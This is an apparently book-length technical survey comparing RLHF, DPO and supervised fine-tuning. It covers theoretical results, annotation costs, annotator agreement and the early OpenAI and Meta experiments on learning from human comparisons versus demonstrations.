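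A companion result concerns demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison against a response the model has just written. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a linear loss, the average update is identical to that of SFT. The pushes against the model's own responses cancel out, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

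Lowering the probability of all the model's own responses equally has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to one. On-policy responses therefore help only if something separates the good ones from the bad. This result holds whatever the policy can represent, but it requires the linear loss, so whether it applies to a given version of SPIN depends on the loss that version uses.

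### The gap in practice

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* come close to the ideal conditions and still show a gap between the two routes. The researchers trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same DPO loss. The direct route trained the model on the human comparisons. In the other route, which the researchers call online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. GPT-4o then judged the summaries from both routes against summaries written by people.

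The SFT model with 1.4 billion parameters had a win rate of 26.2 per cent. DPO raised this to 49.7 per cent and online DPO to 56.1 per cent. A second pass over the human comparisons raised the DPO model's win rate only to 52.2 per cent, whereas a round of online DPO raised it to 59.3 per cent. The reward model used in online DPO had evidently learned something from the comparisons that DPO had missed.

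One possible reason is that redundant examples make training easier even though they add no information. But when the researchers nearly tripled the training examples for online DPO by adding prompts, its win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6. Another possible reason is that reward models benefit more than policies from comparisons of responses from varied sources. But online training still raised the DPO model's win rate from 56.8 to 65.2 when the researchers used a narrow dataset in which GPT-4o compared only responses from the SFT model.

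DPO may also fail to keep the policy near the reference model when the comparisons leave out responses that the policy can produce. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but earlier attempts to add an explicit penalty to DPO had closed only part of it. They reject on theoretical grounds the idea that on-policy responses have value in themselves, since the labels on those responses come from the same existing comparisons.

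A fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better than policies, held up in testing. On held-out comparisons the separate reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for the scores implied by the DPO policy. It was also better at picking the best of 25 summaries. But it is still unclear why the reward model generalises better, since both models started from the same network and learned from the same data.

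### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation rests on the generation–verification gap. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than completing one, and they suppose that people's rule for judging summaries is likewise simpler than the rule for writing good ones. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so a reward model could learn the judging rule from a modest number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well by that rule. DPO searches a much larger set of policies, including some that fit the comparisons but are not the best policy for any simple rule.

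This is compatible with the proof that policies and reward models are interchangeable, because the conversion is harder in one direction. Turning a policy into a reward takes only a logarithm, but turning a reward into a policy requires working out, at every word, how well the possible continuations will score. In a maze, for example, a learner may need only a few successful routes to learn that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn the policy from examples, it would need to see which way to turn at every junction.

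The researchers prove that direct training would match RLHF if it could consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, and if the policy class contained all such policies. The only known way to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first. The theorem does not establish that real networks narrow the search in this way, which remains a hypothesis.

Some evidence supports it. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among the summaries of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy nearly as well as a reward model of the policy's size. The researchers also tried to remove the gap by making writing as simple as judging. When they asked for two-word summaries, online DPO improved the DPO model only from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent. In another test, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Online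 DPO then scored 0.352 and plain DPO 0.354.

The two-word test is more convincing than the ROUGE-L test. The reward model in the ROUGE-L test never saw the reference summaries, so it could hardly learn to score summaries accurately, and a poor reward model would remove the benefit of online training under almost any theory.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation, the claim that a DPO policy judges responses badly because it must also learn to write them. They prove that a policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct response grows by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$ that factor is 2.7, so a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts could learn to rank every correct response above every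 incorrect one and still succeed fewer than three times in a billion. They also trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, against 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model, but produced no correct routes.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO's implied scores to their relying too heavily on particular words. They trained models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, then paraphrased the responses. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implied scores ranked only about 2 per cent correctly. On ordinary chat data, separate reward models were also more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but not when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

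This account explains the held-out results at least as well as Swamy and colleagues' does, but it explains the two-word summaries less well. Razin and colleagues' own theorem on unseen words covers single-token responses, and the separate reward model still does better there, so short responses alone should not remove its advantage. One small experiment with an AI judge is not enough to choose between the two accounts.

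A developer can check whether a task has a generation–verification gap by training reward models and policies of several sizes. If the reward models stop improving at a size where the policies are still getting better, judging is probably the simpler function for a network to learn. Whether people also find judging easier than writing has to be measured separately, with annotators.

### When the reward model or the policy falls short

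In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that both models can represent the truth. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward, and they rate a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, the outcome depends on which model cannot represent the truth.

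| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | A tie if both can represent the same scores; otherwise either can win |

When no available policy is ideal, RLHF with a correct reward model chooses the available policy with the highest value. DPO chooses the one that best predicts people's choices between the reference model's responses, so it may be most accurate on responses that matter less for value. If the limitation is in the reward model instead, RLHF inherits the reward model's errors and DPO avoids them.

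Training DPO on fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses does not always make up for a policy that is too limited. But it can make DPO outperform both standard methods when neither the policy nor the reward model can represent the truth and the two have matching limitations. The labels for these comparisons come from the true preferences, whereas those in Swamy and colleagues' online DPO came from a reward model.

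Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing model of harmlessness as a stand-in for the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers. DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer, and also when they weakened both. The experiments confirm that the effects can occur in a real language model, but the researchers created the limitations deliberately and knew the true reward. A developer knows neither the true reward nor the best policy, and the closest they can come is to measure whether a larger reward model better predicts held-out human choices and whether a larger policy improves under a fixed reward model.

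Their other main result concerns limited data, and it gives RLHF an advantage even when both models can represent the truth. Suppose a reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features of a response. A reward model has to find those $k$ features. A DPO policy must also build into its first word the value of everything likely to follow, which depends on the base model as well as the reward, so its target may involve all $d$ features. In a task with two-token responses and linear models, the error in the estimated reward after $n$ comparisons is at most of order

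$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for the reward model,} \qquad \text{and at least of order } \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

If 10 features out of 1,000 matter and we ignore the constants, DPO's error is about 14 times as large. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of features matter in one fine-tuned reward model. At those rates, with 1,000 features, the ratio falls to roughly 2 to 3.5.

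The reward model's bound assumes a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical at scale. A faster method has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The proof of DPO's minimum error applies only when $n is roughly $d^2$ or more, where the faster method's bound is no better than $d/n$. The advantage over DPO is therefore proved only for the impractical method. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method, though it may favour simple solutions for other reasons.

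To apply the result, a developer would need to know how few features predict people's choices. They could estimate this by fitting reward models that use progressively fewer features. A more direct test is to compare reward learning with DPO at several sample sizes. Shi and colleagues did this with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. Separate reward learning began to outperform DPO's implied scores as the data shrank.

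### What comparisons cannot reveal

All these results assume that comparisons contain enough information to identify the best policy. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that they may not, even if the developer has unlimited, perfectly accurate comparisons. This is because comparisons are ordinal and, as Schulman pointed out, don't record how much better one response is than the other.

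They picture a base model as a collection of ready-made strategies and training as learning which strategy to use for which prompt. There are far more prompts than the model can tell apart, so it must often use the same strategy for prompts that would ideally get different ones. Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the prompts are the voters. The numbers below, patterned on their example, show what goes wrong when a model has to use one strategy for three prompts.

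| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total but comes second on every prompt. Standard RLHF in effect gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so the direct strategy wins by four points to three. Suppose the cautious strategy were worth only 0.1 on each prompt. Every ranking would stay the same, but the cautious strategy's total would fall to 0.3, the lowest of the three. No method that uses only comparisons can distinguish these two situations.

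Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any base model and any way of learning from comparisons, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. With a hundred strategies, that factor is on the order of ten. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real objectives come near it.

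Noisy choices can supply the missing information, because under the standard Bradley–Terry model the size of a difference can be inferred from how often each option is chosen. This helps only if that relationship between frequency and size holds and the developer knows its form. Zhao and colleagues prove an even larger worst-case loss, of order $m$, for a different version of the model in which the odds are proportional to the values themselves.

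Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a simpler proof that comparisons are not enough to determine which model a developer prefers. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a poetry prompt. Two developers can make identical comparisons on both prompts and still want different models, because they care differently about medicine and poetry. Conflicts between prompts also occur in practice. In one DPO run, 27 per cent of the validation examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

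Whitfill and Slocum then asked annotators, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The annotators reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these amounts favoured the preferred response in 51.6 per cent of held-out pairs, about the same as a DPO model's 51.1 per cent. Weighting the pairs by what annotators would pay raised the figures to 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. The model trained on the amounts did worse on differences of style, so its gain came from giving priority to more important differences. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar means the same amount of improvement on every prompt.

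Zhao and colleagues expect the loss to be greater for reasoning than for following instructions. Going back to check a step is a cautious strategy in the table's sense. It wastes time on most problems but prevents a wrong answer on a few, and it is often impossible to tell in advance which problems need it. Most of the backtracking they examined in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 served no purpose. They also gave an AI judge pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and it usually preferred the one without. In instruction following, the kind of response people like on one prompt is more often the kind they would like on every prompt.

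The problem may be less severe in practice than in the test with the AI judge. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test left out cases in which backtracking turns a wrong answer into a correct one. If annotators can recognise wrong answers, backtracking will win some of those comparisons. Whether it wins enough depends on how often it corrects an answer and how much people dislike the extra length. A developer can measure both, and can ask for numerical ratings on a sample of pairs to see whether a few large losses outweigh many small wins. Zhao and colleagues note that a modest number of ratings can remove most of the worst-case loss.

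None of this shows that demonstrations would do better. An annotator can demonstrate backtracking directly, but only after someone has decided that backtracking is worthwhile.

### Behaviour the base model already has

Demonstrations and rewards should have much the same effect when the base model can already do what the developer wants. Li and Liu (2026) argue this in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, using an analogy with free energy in physics, which balances low energy against disorder. In their version, training minimizes the model's expected energy plus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base model $p_0$. For reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward, which gives the RLHF objective with the base model as reference. For SFT, they choose the energy $-\beta \log (p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$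 is the distribution of demonstrations, so the minimum is $p_{\text{demo}}$ itself. In both cases, training reweights responses that the base model could already give.

The SFT half of the argument is partly true by definition, since Li and Liu worked backwards from the distribution that SFT aims for. SFT in practice has no penalty for moving away from the base model. The shared formula is most informative when the demonstrations resemble what the base model already writes, and it fails when they require something the base model gives almost no probability.

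Li and Liu call training elicitation when it makes reachable behaviour more reliable, and creation when it brings new behaviour within reach. What counts as reachable depends on how many attempts the developer can make. A base model readily produces much of instruction following, formatting and style, and they expect demonstrations and preferences to look similar there. Rarer behaviour may appear only after many attempts. Training with a reward can reinforce those successes and make them common, while ordinary demonstrations may not include them. A fair comparison is then between RL and SFT on successes selected by the same reward. Some long tasks need search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps before any complete success appears. Behaviour that the base model cannot reach at all requires new information.

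It is fairly simple to sample the base model repeatedly and count how often the wanted behaviour appears. If it appears once in a thousand attempts on average, a thousand samples have a 63 per cent chance of including it and three thousand have a 95 per cent chance. Failing to find it proves less, because a different prompt or sampling method might have produced it. Li and Liu offer no single way to measure what is reachable, and they report no experiments of their own.

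### Why the choice needs an experiment

The theorems depend on quantities that a developer can rarely observe before training, such as the true reward, the best policy and the value of strategies that nobody has yet compared. To use the available substitutes, the developer must first collect comparisons and train several models, and by then much of the annotation budget may be spent.

The theorems also have opposing implications for some tasks. Swamy and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to have its largest advantage in long tasks that need planning, because writing is much harder than judging in those tasks. Zhao and colleagues expect comparisons to be least adequate for reasoning, which includes many of the same tasks. Both could be right, since one claim concerns the training method and the other the labels, but neither paper gives effect sizes that would let a developer calculate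 the net effect.

Most importantly, none of these papers accounts for the relative cost of comparisons and demonstrations. A bound on the error after $n$ comparisons does not show whether spending the same money on written answers would have helped more. That depends on how quickly and how well annotators do each task, and on how much a particular model improves as a result.

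## What annotators can write, what they can judge, and what each costs

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) timed the same trained labellers as they wrote summaries of passages from novels and compared pairs of summaries written by a model. They produced comparisons three times as fast as demonstrations.

That ratio depends on how much there is to read, because a labeller has to read the passage before doing either job. Suppose reading takes two minutes, writing a summary takes ten and choosing between two summaries takes two. The demonstration then takes three times as long as the comparison. If reading takes an hour instead, the demonstration takes only 13 per cent longer than the comparison.

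The time a comparison takes varies a good deal. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each made 100 preference judgements about helpfulness and 100 about harmlessness, averaging just under a minute per judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers about a source document, and each comparison took about seven minutes (419 seconds).

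Finding out why an annotator prefers a response can be quick or slow. The people in *PERSONAJUDGE* talked through their reasons afterwards, which took about five times as long as the judgement. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list, which added only 36 seconds to each pair. Annotators marked nearly five disliked passages per response. Highlighting partly fixes a weakness of plain comparisons, in which one bad sentence counts against the whole response.

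### Where the published prices come from

*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) reports crowdworker pay of about $15 to $20 an hour. At that rate, a 57-second judgement costs 24 to 32 cents in wages and a seven-minute one costs $1.75 to $2.33, so a single price for "a comparison" applies to only one kind of comparison.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) quote $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. From these prices they estimate that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, although the prices give a range of 0.75 to 1.5 times. Nobody is known to have paid either price for the corresponding kind of label.

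The demonstration price comes from *Dynabench* (2021), which gives the cost of creating and checking examples for natural language inference. In that task an annotator typically reads one sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The creators of three datasets privately reported costs of about $0.50, $0.64 and $1.00 per example. Annotators for the most expensive dataset tried to fool a model. These figures probably understate the cost of demonstrations for an assistant, because writing one sentence is much less work than writing a full answer to a user's question.

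*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculates the price of one human comparison as $0.67. Google Cloud's list price for classifying text averaged about 11 cents per 50 words, and a Reddit post with two summaries came to 304 words. The calculation leaves out the cost of training annotators and any premium for expertise.

Other estimates are no firmer. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use $1.30 per comparison, which they derived from a different project that had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers and collected between 39,000 and 45,000 examples. They describe this as what similar data might cost to commission today, and it covers only labour. *HRLAIF* (2024) prices a pair judged by three annotators at ¥6.3, or roughly 30 US cents per judgement. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025 preprint edition), puts the 2026 price of one human preference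 label at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

Prices for expert writing are harder to find, and Raghavendra and colleagues note that the developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay annotators. The cost ratio could be quite different for experts. If a chemist charges $100 an hour, takes an hour to write an answer and needs ten minutes to compare two, a demonstration costs six times as much as a comparison. If the chemist has to work through the problem for half an hour before comparing the answers, the demonstration costs only one and a half times as much. Such differences can change the best way to divide a budget, which fixed-budget experiments test directly.

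### How often annotators agree

A cheap label is of little use if another annotator would have chosen the other response. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement for InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues for Reddit summaries, and Anthropic for its early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

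| Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers, with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers, who produced no training data | 77.3% |
| Reddit summaries: researchers with one another | 73% |
| Reddit summaries: labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Reddit summaries: labellers with one another, on the training data | 72% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers | about 63% |

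The researchers' 73 per cent has a margin of error of four points, so we can't conclude that labellers agreed with researchers more than researchers agreed with one another. Anthropic's figure may be lower because the company chose crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model, didn't filter them by agreement, and largely let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful. The 63 per cent measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as agreement between annotators.

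Annotators do not necessarily agree more when they read more. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47 for their seven-minute comparisons, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. For an even two-way choice, that corresponds to about 73 per cent agreement, much the same as for short summaries.

### One label and many labels

A simple model shows what these rates imply. Suppose that every pair has a response most people prefer, and that each annotator independently picks it with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both pick it or both miss it, so the agreement rate $a$ and the reliability $p$ are related by

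$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

Agreement of 72 per cent gives $p = 0.83$, so about one label in six goes against the majority preference. At 63 per cent agreement, about one in four does, if researchers and crowdworkers are equally reliable. When $p = 0.83$, taking the majority of three labels raises the chance of picking the preferred response to 92 per cent, and taking the majority of five raises it to 96 per cent.

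Data from Stiennon and colleagues test this model. On pairs with enough labels, individual labellers agreed with researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77 per cent. The model predicts 78 per cent for three labellers and at most 83 per cent for any number, because the researchers also make errors.

The rise in agreement with researchers when three labels are combined suggests that much of the disagreement was random variation around a preference that most people shared. If annotators had been unanimous on 44 per cent of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, they would also have agreed 72 per cent of the time, but a majority of three would have matched a researcher no more often than a single label would.

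The arithmetic doesn't show whether a disagreement is a mistake or a minority taste, but asking the same person twice can help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9 per cent of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and people could also change their answer to "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. Still, some disagreement between annotators evidently comes from people without a stable preference.

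Developers usually buy one label for each of many pairs instead of several labels for each of a few. Fitting the reward model's scores to thousands of choices at once averages out random errors to some extent, though it takes training experiments to show how well models learn from unreliable labels. This averaging doesn't reduce errors that annotators share. If most annotators are impressed by a confident tone, more labels will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score confident responses higher.

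Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, annotators agreed on 57.3 per cent of comparisons and 44.2 per cent of absolute scores. Part of that gap may be chance, because people agree less often by luck when a scale has more possible answers.

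Agreement also falls as the responses become more alike. Stiennon and colleagues found rates of about 85 per cent for their best labellers on the easiest pairs, and about 65 per cent for their weakest labellers on pairs of samples from one RLHF-trained policy. This qualifies the claim that comparisons give finer control. Comparisons can register a small difference between two good responses, but each label is least reliable on such pairs, and a developer needs more labels as the model improves.

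### Why Meta moved its effort to comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes how the company made this choice at scale. Meta began with public instruction data, but its results improved notably when it set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of a smaller number written by its own vendors' annotators. It stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations, then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

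Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. Its researchers also compared annotators' answers with samples from the SFT model by hand for 180 examples. The samples were often competitive with the human answers, which suggested that annotation effort would be more useful for comparisons.

The report also argues more generally that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and that the skill of the best writers limits what a model can learn from SFT. It adds that people are arguably more consistent when they compare answers, and can judge answers that are better than any they could write.

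The check of 180 examples is a good reason to stop buying demonstrations of the same quality. The general argument has less support, since Meta reports no measurements of how much annotators varied as writers or as judges. Meta does present a chart in which the worst answers disappear over successive rounds of training. However, according to Lambert's Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 2*, the scores in that chart come from Meta's own reward model, and RLHF is designed to raise such scores.

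Lambert, as an outsider, also estimated the cost of the comparisons. The post gives both $25 million and, after a correction, more than $8 million, or between $6 and $18 per comparison. Even at $100 each, all the demonstrations together would have cost less than $3 million. By these estimates, the comparisons cost much more in total, though a single comparison may be cheaper than a single demonstration.

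### Whether people can judge better than they write

Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave high-quality responses, and crowdworkers preferred its model's responses to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. The model had learned from crowdworkers' choices, so this is some evidence that such choices can train a model to write slightly better than professionals. But crowdworkers also judged the comparison. If they preferred, say, longer answers, the model would have learned to write them and could have won for that reason. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a measure of performance on real tasks.

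The 2021 work on novels shows that models trained with good judges can still write worse than those judges. Two labellers read each of 40 recent books, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. They agreed on which of the models' summaries were better nearly 80 per cent of the time, a high rate for this field. Yet the best models, trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, wrote significantly worse summaries than the labellers did.

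A cleaner test would have the same people write answers and rank other people's, then check both against an independent standard, such as a known correct solution. None of these studies did that. People can plausibly rank answers that are better than any they could write when the task is writing prose, because readers are the final authority on what reads well. This is more doubtful when an answer can be wrong in ways a reader won't notice.

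### When judging is the harder job

Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, even though anyone could have checked the links by clicking on them.

Comparing two answers can take longer than writing one when the answers make specialist claims. A pharmacist might write a correct paragraph about a drug interaction from memory in a few minutes, but need much longer to check every claim in two long answers by a model. Similarly, programmers know what each part of their own program is for, but to compare two long programs they didn't write, they have to work out two unfamiliar designs, perhaps to find a fault that appears only when a list is empty. Automatic tests can help, but someone has to write them, and they catch only the faults that person thought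 of. In such cases, a comparison may be quick only because the annotator skipped the checking.

One remedy is to divide the task. The books in OpenAI's study averaged more than 100,000 words, too long to read for every label, so the researchers had a model summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. For training, labellers judged each summary only against the text immediately below it. This reduced the reading needed for each label, but labellers could not see errors that built up between levels. Labellers who had read the whole book rated the final summaries significantly lower than labellers had rated any of the separate steps.

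## Experiments that added comparisons to demonstrations, 2020 to 2022

The early evidence for RLHF in language models comes mainly from two OpenAI projects, one on summarising Reddit posts and one on following instructions. In both, people clearly preferred a model trained on demonstrations and comparisons to one trained on demonstrations alone. Anthropic also studied how well each kind of training teaches a model to recognise good answers.

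The early experiments support the claim that comparisons can improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations. They don't establish that comparisons are the better kind of data, because they leave open whether the same effort spent on demonstrations would have improved the model as much. Later experiments gave both kinds of data the same budget, or kept the data fixed and changed only the training method.

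### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, which served as free demonstrations. They automatically removed duplicates, some profanity and any summary outside 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts.

Collecting the 64,832 comparisons was expensive. It took thousands of hours of work by paid labellers, whom the researchers trained and supervised closely. Even at two thousand hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes on average. Labellers first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities, and then compared the two.

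To test the models, labellers chose between a model's summary and the poster's own. They preferred the summaries of the RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, 45 per cent of its summaries got the top score, compared with 20 per cent of those by the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent of the posters' own. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included.

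Some of this advantage came from length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which had room for more information. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting a formula that predicted the labellers' choices from which models wrote the summaries and how their lengths compared. They then used it to predict the choices if the lengths had been equal. The larger RLHF model's win rate over the posters' summaries fell by about five points, to about 65 per cent. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

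Copying doesn't explain the rest, because at 6.7 billion parameters the RLHF model here overlapped slightly less with the original posts than the supervised model did (46 against 49 per cent). Ziegler and colleagues' earlier RLHF model, by contrast, had learned to copy whole sentences.

The reward model also learned from comparisons to tell similar summaries apart. When labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84 per cent). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But it also learned to favour length more than people do. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while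 people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

### From Reddit to news

The same models then summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* without any further training. Labellers scored the results out of seven.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with example news summaries in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
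| RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

All the models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters. The RLHF model came close to a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. The model trained with only Reddit demonstrations did slightly worse than the base model with a few examples in its prompt.

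The RLHF model did well partly because the reward model still predicted labellers' preferences on news. It matched their choices in 66.5 per cent of news comparisons, about as often as labellers agreed with one another.

Length affects these scores too. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that an extra hundred characters added 0.38 points to the supervised Reddit model's score and 0.87 to the RLHF model's. The RLHF model's summaries were 48 characters longer, so length accounts for between a fifth and a half of its 0.84-point lead. These estimates also suggest that the effect of length differs between models, which the formula for the Reddit results did not allow for.

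Labellers preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summaries, so coming close to the references is a weaker result than it sounds. The references were highlights from the news sites and were often written for readers who had seen the headline. Among the 20 cases where a labeller had marked the reference at least three points lower, the researchers found that 13 references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

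### The demonstrations nobody bought

Stiennon and colleagues did not spend as much labour on high-quality demonstrations as on comparisons. They say so in their discussion of limitations and in an appendix, where they explain that a fair test against supervised training would have needed a similar amount of labeller time, which was "prohibitively expensive".

This is understandable, because a second project of the same size would have roughly doubled the labelling bill. But the gap between 61 and 43 per cent therefore reflects the difference between using only free summaries from Reddit and adding thousands of hours of skilled work to them.

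When OpenAI later collected data on summaries of novels, labellers made three comparisons in the time it took to write one demonstration. At that rate, labellers could have written roughly 21,600 demonstrations for the missing baseline in the time spent on the 64,832 comparisons. The true number might have been higher, because labellers on the Reddit project also had to write down what they took each summary to mean.

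Another 21,600 summaries like the posters' would probably have changed little, because the supervised models already had more than five times as many. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would be expected to win only half of its comparisons with them, and the supervised model's 43 per cent was already close to that. Better summaries might have helped much more. If trained labellers had written summaries that beat the posters' 70 per cent of the time, a model that imitated the labellers perfectly would also have beaten the posters 70 per cent of the time.

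A model trained to imitate examples can do somewhat better than those examples. T5, a Google language model trained on the news summaries, scored 5.92 on the news test, while the reference summaries it learned from scored 5.54. Still, the Reddit result depends heavily on who wrote the demonstrations.

The RLHF models had one more advantage. With a reward model, reinforcement learning needs posts but no reference summaries, so it could use 287,790 posts, including many whose summaries the researchers had filtered out. The drawback was the computing required, about 320 GPU-days to train the larger policy.

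### The data behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to many by tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to follow whatever instructions customers sent to the company's API, the service developers use to access its models. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses.

| Training stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | What people added |
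|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | One written answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Before the researchers dropped ties, the 33,207 rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each ranking covered. The 12,725 demonstrations are less varied than one might expect from their number, because the researchers made several training examples from some of the instructions by attaching different sets of sample questions and answers to them.

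The table also shows an advantage for RLHF that has nothing to do with the comparisons themselves. The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers, who supplied only 11 per cent of the demonstration prompts but 80 per cent of the ranking prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts. The demonstrations were also short. Half of the answers to labellers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, whereas customers most often asked the model to generate text, such as a story.

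In other respects the researchers gave supervised training a good chance to do well. They trained the SFT model for 16 passes through the demonstrations and used the reward model to choose the final version, so the baseline also benefited a little from comparisons. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people liked its answers better after more passes. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' objection that the SFT loss is a poor guide to quality.

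### How often people preferred InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of two points. Ouyang and colleagues plot the rates for the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models but do not give the numbers. From least to most preferred, they generally rank the models as GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, SFT, and the models trained with PPO.

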